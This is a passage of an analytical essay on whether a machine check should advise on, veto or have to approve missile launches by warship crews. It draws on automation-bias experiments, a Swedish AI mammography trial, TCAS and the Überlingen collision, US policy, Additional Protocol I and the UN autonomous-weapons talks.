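In the third experiment, Lu and colleagues gave some of their 336 participants a button to request a second opinion. Among everyone who had the button, under-reliance still rose and accuracy did not change significantly. The researchers also took 31 people who had used the button at least once, and whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, and matched them with similar people who had no button. The button users accepted 47 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61 per cent for their matches, and did not reject significantly more of its right answers. Their accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for their matches, but this difference could be due to chance.

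The evidence is weak, even after matching, because it comes from 31 people who chose for themselves whether to ask for a second opinion. The benefit also disappeared when the second opinions mostly disagreed with the AI. But the idea is plausible, because people asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong, which suggests that some of them could tell when they needed help.

More than 60 per cent of the people who had the button never pressed it, which is a drawback for air defence. A crew that is certain it faces an attack has no reason to ask for a second opinion, and the crews that shot down friendly aircraft were often quite certain. A request button might suit quieter periods, when operators are sorting unknown tracks, but before a launch the machine would have to give its opinion unprompted.

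#### Learning the machine's mistakes

Working with a machine may also change how people judge without it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people sorted ambiguous images with help from an AI that made a systematic mistake. In the third experiment, they kept making the same mistake when they later worked without the AI. They also showed the same bias on images with no right answer, which suggests that they had learned the AI's way of classifying.

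If missile crews learned in the same way, their mistakes and the machine's would gradually become less independent, even if they were independent when the navy bought the machine. The navy could watch for this by repeating its audit of shared mistakes every few months.

### A trial with 106,000 women

Medicine has tested machine advice on a far larger scale than any military has. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, so a human second opinion is already standard. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women compared this with AI-supported reading. The software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

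Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (The Lancet, January 2026). Radiologists using the AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44 per cent reduction in the work of reading scans (ecancer, 2026).

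Cancers diagnosed between screenings are the nearest equivalent to missed threats. Counting them is a stricter test of the software than counting the cancers found at screening, because some of the extra cancers it finds there might never have caused trouble. These between-screening cancers were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that the AI group missed no more cancers than the other group, but only weak evidence that it missed fewer.

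This test had professionals do their normal work with an AI that was good at the task. It counters the suspicion that people and machines can only hinder each other. But the results are for the arrangement as a whole, so they do not show how often a radiologist and the software disagreed, or which was right when they did.

A warship lacks several of the conditions that made the arrangement work in breast screening. A radiologist can spend minutes on a difficult scan and call the woman back for more tests, so a false alarm causes worry and expense but seldom irreversible harm. A crew that fires on a false alarm can seldom stop the missile.

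Doctors also find out whether they were right, because biopsies and later diagnoses reveal which scans had shown cancer. Developers can train and test their software on many of these cases. Navies have many recordings of harmless traffic but few of real attacks, and even fewer of attacks that looked like harmless traffic.

Unlike a tumour, an enemy could also study the software and change its own appearance to get past it. It could first use a disguise on the day of the attack, so a good record against last year's contacts would give limited reassurance.

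Even with 106,000 women, the trial could not settle whether the AI reduced the cancers found between screenings. Mistaken launches are far rarer, so no navy could run an equivalent trial with live weapons. The simulated watches proposed earlier could include enough attacks for a statistically reliable result. But crews would then come to expect more attacks than they would meet at sea and might fire more readily, so some watches would have to contain no attack.

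The Swedish software's way of dividing the radiologists' attention may be easier to borrow. On a ship, a program could score every track continuously and send the doubtful ones to a second operator while the aircraft were still several minutes away. That operator would look at the evidence without seeing the first operator's label. The crew would then learn of any disagreement while there was still time to radio the aircraft or ask the carrier which of its jets were due back.

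## Who authorises the launch once a machine has a say

Some disagreements will remain after a second operator has looked at the evidence, and the crew may still want to fire. An officer formally keeps engagement authority whether the machine's role is an advisory check, a veto or a required concurrence, because none of these lets software start a launch. But they differ greatly in what they allow the officer to do in the last minute.

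### Sixty seconds

Suppose a destroyer's crew declares a contact hostile and has 60 seconds to launch a missile in time to stop it. Twenty seconds in, the machine classifies the contact as a friendly jet.

Under an advisory check, the officer may fire at any moment. If the missile launches at 10 seconds, the warning is useful only if the crew can still abort the shot. If the officer has waited, 40 seconds remain to read the warning, radio the jet and decide. The machine gives the officer more information, but the officer alone still decides whether to fire.

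A veto can't block a launch until the machine produces its answer at 20 seconds, so a crew in a hurry can fire before then unless the designer adds a short compulsory wait. At 20 seconds the veto locks the launcher, and the decision passes to whoever may unlock it. If that is the same officer, the veto adds little more than another button to press. If it is somebody else, and getting an answer takes 15 seconds, the officer has to ask by 45 seconds to have it by 60. If the override belongs to a commander on another ship, no override is possible when communications fail.

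Under required concurrence, nobody can launch in the first 20 seconds, because the machine has not yet classified the contact as "hostile". Nobody can launch after its objection either, unless its answer changes. The crew can still try to supply better evidence, for example by pointing a camera at the contact. If the answer changes to "hostile" at 50 seconds, the crew has ten seconds left to fire. A crew that expected to be hit would also be tempted to enter whatever produced that answer, which is another reason to keep the crew's labels out of the machine's input.

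If the machine's role is advisory or limited to a veto, the officer can still fire when it fails and gives no answer, just as if the ship had no second-opinion layer. The danger is that the crew may not notice the failure, because a working machine that has found nothing wrong is also silent. Gettysburg's crew had already been misled by the silence of faulty IFF. A line on the display showing when the program last assessed that track would help the crew tell whether the machine was working.

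If the machine must concur before a launch, the ship cannot fire its missiles when the machine fails. A navy could add a time limit, so that the officer alone may fire if the machine has not produced a result within 40 seconds. The ship could then defend itself, but the machine would offer no protection in cases too difficult for it to assess in time, and a determined crew could wait for the limit to pass. Having no time limit would be much worse, because an enemy able to jam the machine's inputs could stop the ship from firing.

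A machine can also malfunction by objecting to every launch. If each override takes 15 seconds, the crew of a ship facing four missiles would spend a minute on overrides.

| Situation | Who can launch under an advisory check | Under a veto with override | Under required concurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 seconds, no answer yet | Officer | Officer | Nobody |
| 20 to 60 seconds, machine objects | Officer, after a warning | Whoever holds the override | Nobody, unless the machine changes its answer |
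| Machine silent throughout | Officer | Officer | Nobody |
| Machine broken and objecting to everything | Officer | Whoever holds the override, one shot at a time | Nobody |

### Decisions made before the contact appears

People ashore have to choose the rules behind that table, probably months before the ship sails. For some contacts, they will have more influence over the launch than the officer at the console.

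#### The threshold

Suppose the machine blocks a launch whenever it estimates the chance of an attack to be below a set figure. Setting that figure at 50 per cent treats shooting down a friendly jet as being as bad as letting the ship be hit, though an engineer might leave it there because it looks neutral. The commander from the earlier calculation had a threshold of one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. If the machine's estimates were accurate, it would block every launch that commander wanted to make when the chance of an attack was between 9 and 50 per cent.

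For a full airliner, a threshold of 50 per cent would be about right. So the machine needs at least two thresholds, and separate estimates of how likely the contact is to be an airliner and how likely it is to be a friendly jet.

Setting the machine's threshold takes the same kind of judgement as choosing between "weapons free" and "weapons tight", so the commanders who make that choice should probably set the threshold too. One order could change both settings. The supplier would be responsible for keeping the machine's percentages accurate, because an update can make them less accurate even if nobody changes the threshold.

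#### The off switch

A captain who switches off the second-opinion layer in effect overrides it for every shot until it is switched back on, before seeing any of them. A navy has good reason to allow this, since the machine may be broken, but it could limit each shutdown to a fixed period and require the captain to report it at once. The display could also show plainly that the layer is off, so that a new watch does not assume it is working.

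General rules about autonomous weapons may not suit a machine that can only block a launch. During UN talks in September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged diplomats to keep draft wording under which only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters, and people can deactivate the system. Deactivation is normally the cautious choice for a machine that fires, but if the machine only blocks launches, deactivating it removes a restraint and leaves the weapon ready to fire.

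#### The model and its supplier

An update can change which contacts the machine objects to without any change in the written rules. Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, requires retesting after software changes to check that safety features still work. The Pentagon added rules on AI-written software in September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and developers must record which models and significant datasets they used. But a network retrained on new radar tracks may behave differently even if its code stays the same, so a navy would also have to treat new training data as a safety-critical change.

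The supplier may also be able to change the model. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, instructs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. With a veto layer, a company that could alter the model remotely might be able to stop a warship from firing.

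On 25 September 2026, a US federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, as a supply-chain risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The ruling still stood in mid-November, although Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

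The case suggests that an American warship's veto would have to run on computers the Navy controls, with updates the Navy approves, although the case concerned general-purpose models, not launch vetoes. This arrangement would remove the supplier's influence, but it would also let the Navy weaken the veto without anyone outside knowing. Approval of updates could go to a safety office that does not answer to the commanders whose shots the machine blocks.

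### Two machines that pilots already obey

Civil aviation had to decide what pilots should do when a machine and a person give opposite orders. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are on course to collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. About 43 seconds before the collision, a Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb, while the freighter's TCAS issued one to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction, and the freighter's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided.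 All 71 people aboard died. The controller had been working alone at two workstations, and the visual display of his conflict alert was out of action because of maintenance.

Either rule would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. But the crews had no consistent rule, because the international guidance and the Tupolev operator's manuals were unclear about which instruction took priority. A similar conflict had caused a near miss between two Japanese airliners in January 2001.

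In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for civil aviation, made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Under the rules, once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, or leaves the assigned path to follow it, the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others that the manoeuvre affects. The controller takes responsibility back when the conflict is over.

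An automatic system on US Air Force F-16s has even more power, because it can take control from the pilot. The Air Force began fitting this ground-collision avoidance system in 2014, mainly because pilots were losing consciousness in hard turns or losing track of the ground. The system compares the jet's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the pilot has not reacted by the last moment when recovery is possible, it rolls the jet upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and hands back control. It has saved more than ten pilots. Its engineers put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third, because they wanted pilots to leave it switched on. Pilots can still override it.

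It was easier to give these two machines authority because they measure distances, speeds and heights, and do not have to work out who is flying an aircraft or what that person intends. They also do not have to contend with an adversary. TCAS depends on transponders whose owners want to avoid a collision, and terrain is not disguised, whereas a missile crew may be tracking an enemy who has studied the software.

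The airliner and fighter systems also have a safe action available. A needless climb burns some of an airliner's fuel and slightly disrupts traffic, and a needless pull-up may spoil a fighter's attack, but a needless block on a launch may lead to the loss of a ship. The people involved also have different interests, because a pilot who gives way to the ground-collision system is protecting their own life, whereas a crew that gives way to a launch veto accepts more danger to itself to protect someone else.

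In air defence, an interrogator like the Igla-1's comes closest to meeting these conditions, since it blocks a shot only when it receives a friendly reply. Software that infers "friendly" from speed and flight path is much further from meeting them. A navy could therefore have one machine block the shot when it receives a valid encrypted reply, but only warn the crew when the model estimates that the target is friendly. But the Überlingen collision is a reason to write down that order of priority before the ship sails and train every crew on the same version.

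### What the rules require

Most rules on military AI are about machines that fire. They tend to address whether a person had enough control over an attack, and seldom whether a machine should be able to stop one.

#### US policy

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A machine check that can only object to a launch or block it neither selects nor engages targets, so adding one would not turn a crew-fired missile system into an autonomous weapon.

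The directive requires all weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that this phrase has no agreed definition. US diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The policy also does not require a person in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the policy then in force. The current directive exempts some supervised autonomous weapons from its special senior review, including those that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

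It is harder to say whether a veto without an override would satisfy the directive. On one reading, judgement over the use of force includes the judgement that force is necessary, which such a veto would take away. On another, the directive is about force that somebody uses, and a blocked missile is not force. The second reading fits the directive's purpose better, because its guidelines are meant to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements". The 2012 version, which FAS quotes, defined these as force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend as targets, so a failure to fire would not count. A shot at a misidentified friendly jet may not clearly fit the definition either, since the crew meant to hit that contact but was wrong about what it was.

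The policy may soon change. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The 90 days ended in September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Congress may add its own limits. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported on a Senate panel's approval of such rules in July, but that approval does not make them law.

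In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that people remain in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

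#### The duty to verify and to call off

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The Protocol counts defensive fire as an attack, so these duties can apply to a missile battery defending a city.

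For fighting at sea or in the air, the article requires "all reasonable precautions", a standard the Red Cross's commentary on the Protocol describes as slightly less demanding than "feasible precautions". The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. It still accepts that commanders must take feasible precautions.

In the 60-second example, the legal question is whether the objection at 20 seconds makes it "apparent" that the target is not a military one. If the machine reports only that the contact is 60 per cent likely to be an airliner, the objection probably does not meet that test. A match with a scheduled flight climbing in its corridor might, if the crew has time to read it. The duty to cancel or suspend could also apply after launch, if the crew can still abort the missile.

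Britain and several other states declared when they joined the Protocol that "feasible" means practicable in all the circumstances at the time. That probably creates a duty to consult a working machine when there are a few seconds to do so, and makes it hard to justify switching one off for convenience. It does not clearly oblige a navy to buy one, because the duty falls on people who decide with the equipment they have. Article 57 also does not protect friendly jets. Their pilots depend on their own side's orders and safety rules, so a navy could meet its Article 57 obligations with a check that recognised only civilian aircraft.

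#### Promises and negotiations

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is a set of non-binding commitments. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It calls for training so that people who use military AI or approve its use understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. It also calls for safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Both commitments suit an advisory check, but the declaration gives no guidance on whether to follow a trained officer or a well-tested machine when their assessments differ.

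The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of experts (the GGE on LAWS), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes such weapons in much the same way. A machine check that can only stop a launch doesn't fit either description, but a battery that fires automatically might, even with such a check fitted.

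The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, their chair told a later meeting that the report requires control and human judgement so that attacks comply with the law of armed conflict. The report also includes measures on responsibility and accountability. Governments already interpret the requirement differently. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. Türkiye, in another United Nations transcript, said that the wording created no new legal standard and did not demand constant direct control.

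The report is weaker than earlier drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, and that the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The Ukrainian outlet Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the American and Russian delegations also removed a requirement that a person verify AI-identified targets before a strike. That requirement would have been the reverse of a second-opinion layer, because a person would have checked the machine's target.

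When the convention's member states met in November to decide what to do next, a majority wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. On 21 November the states agreed to "develop" an instrument over the next two years, because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The experts may recommend that it become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said this possibility is "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

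A machine veto can make automatic firing safer, but it adds no human judgement. If the instrument requires human control, governments may still be tempted to count a veto towards that requirement.

Some states have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These pledges were aimed at machines that might start a nuclear war, but the 2022 wording also seems to rule out a machine that could block a president's order, because blocking it would affect how people execute the decision. The first version of the Political Declaration contained a similar promise, but the United States dropped it from the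 final text.

### Who answers for the shot

A second-opinion layer would leave a record, so after a wrong engagement investigators could see, for example, that the machine objected at 20 seconds and the officer fired at 35. Military inquiries generally judge commanders on the information they had at the time, as investigators did when they found the Gettysburg captain's decision wrong. The machine's objection would be part of that information, and an officer could no longer say there had been no sign that the aircraft was friendly.

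Devitt distinguishes recklessness, where a person can foresee harm but does nothing to prevent it, from negligence, where the person does not consider that harm likely. An officer who read the objection and fired without looking at the evidence might be reckless, and one who never looked at the screen might be negligent. An officer who read the warning, called the aircraft, got no answer and fired at 58 seconds may be neither, even if the aircraft turns out to be friendly.

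Treating the machine's objection as proof of fault would be unfair, because many objections will be mistaken. In the worked example with 1,000 contacts, the crew calls 19 harmless contacts and 48 real threats hostile. If the machine's errors are independent of the crew's, it objects about 23 times, and about one in five of those objections concerns a real attacker. If it repeats 60 per cent of the crew's false alarms, it objects about 12 times, and nearly two in five of those objections concern a real attacker. An inquiry would therefore need the machine's whole record, including the times when an officer saved the ship by overruling it.

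#### Firing and holding fire

The record could also influence officers before they fire. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the result is the same. Officers who mistakenly hold fire because the machine objected can point to its objection, but if they mistakenly fire despite it, the log is evidence against them. Fear of an inquiry could therefore make even an advisory check work partly as a veto.

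The US Navy's history does not fit that pattern. The captain of USS Stark, who did not fire at his attacker, lost his command, received a letter of reprimand and retired. Will Rogers of the Vincennes, who did fire, kept his command until the end of his tour and received a medal for his service as captain. Two cases are not much evidence, and the inquiries considered more than the decision to fire. But a captain who knew both stories might well conclude that holding fire was the greater risk to both his career and his ship.

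An officer who fires with the machine's agreement can put some of the blame on the machine. If the rules require that agreement before firing, this applies to every shot. A navy could tell officers in advance that the machine's agreement is no defence if they ignored other evidence. It could also promise not to punish officers merely for overruling the machine, and ask them to log a short reason afterwards, when there is time.

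#### The dispute over responsibility

One view is that the commander should remain responsible whatever equipment is installed. Devitt cites Miller, who wrote in 2020 that commanders need enough control over weapons to prevent violations of the law of war by their forces. In his view, responsible commanders use only weapons whose purpose, capabilities and limits they understand. This position is attractive because somebody always answers for an attack, and that person has a strong reason to refuse equipment that does not work.

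Devitt argues that people deserve blame only if they understand the situation, can intervene and are free to decide. If software takes those conditions away, an officer may not deserve the blame but is likely to receive it anyway. Such an officer becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system he or she barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. Devitt warns that the people who create, deploy and maintain such systems may face little accountability. She therefore treats military organisations as morally responsible too, while acknowledging the objection that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame.

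In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, it might be unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine, which would leave nobody to hold responsible.

With a second-opinion layer, Sparrow's problem hardly arises when the crew fires at the wrong aircraft, because a person chose the target and wanted the launch. Devitt's conditions still matter. An officer who gets an advisory check and has 40 seconds to decide meets them fairly well, but one who gets only the word "hostile" and has five seconds may not. Devitt makes an exception for people whose own actions left them uninformed, so a captain who switched the layer off could not use the lack of a warning as a defence.

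The hard case is a wrongly blocked launch. Suppose a strict veto stops a shot at a real missile, and 30 sailors die. The officer tried to fire, the supplier delivered software that passed its tests, a committee chose the threshold a year earlier, and somebody else approved last month's update. Each may have acted reasonably, and none of them decided that this missile should go unanswered. Defenders of the veto might reply that the navy as a whole accepted this risk, as it accepts the risk that a launcher will jam, although a jam is an accident and the veto worked as designed.

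A navy could narrow the gap in accountability by requiring named people to sign for the machine's threshold for objecting to a launch, the rule for what happens when it gives no answer, the power to switch it off, and each new version of the model. The log would have to record which version was running, what evidence it had and when its answer appeared on the screen. If the machine blocked a launch, the most useful witnesses might be the people ashore who signed for these decisions, because the officer on the ship was trying to fire.
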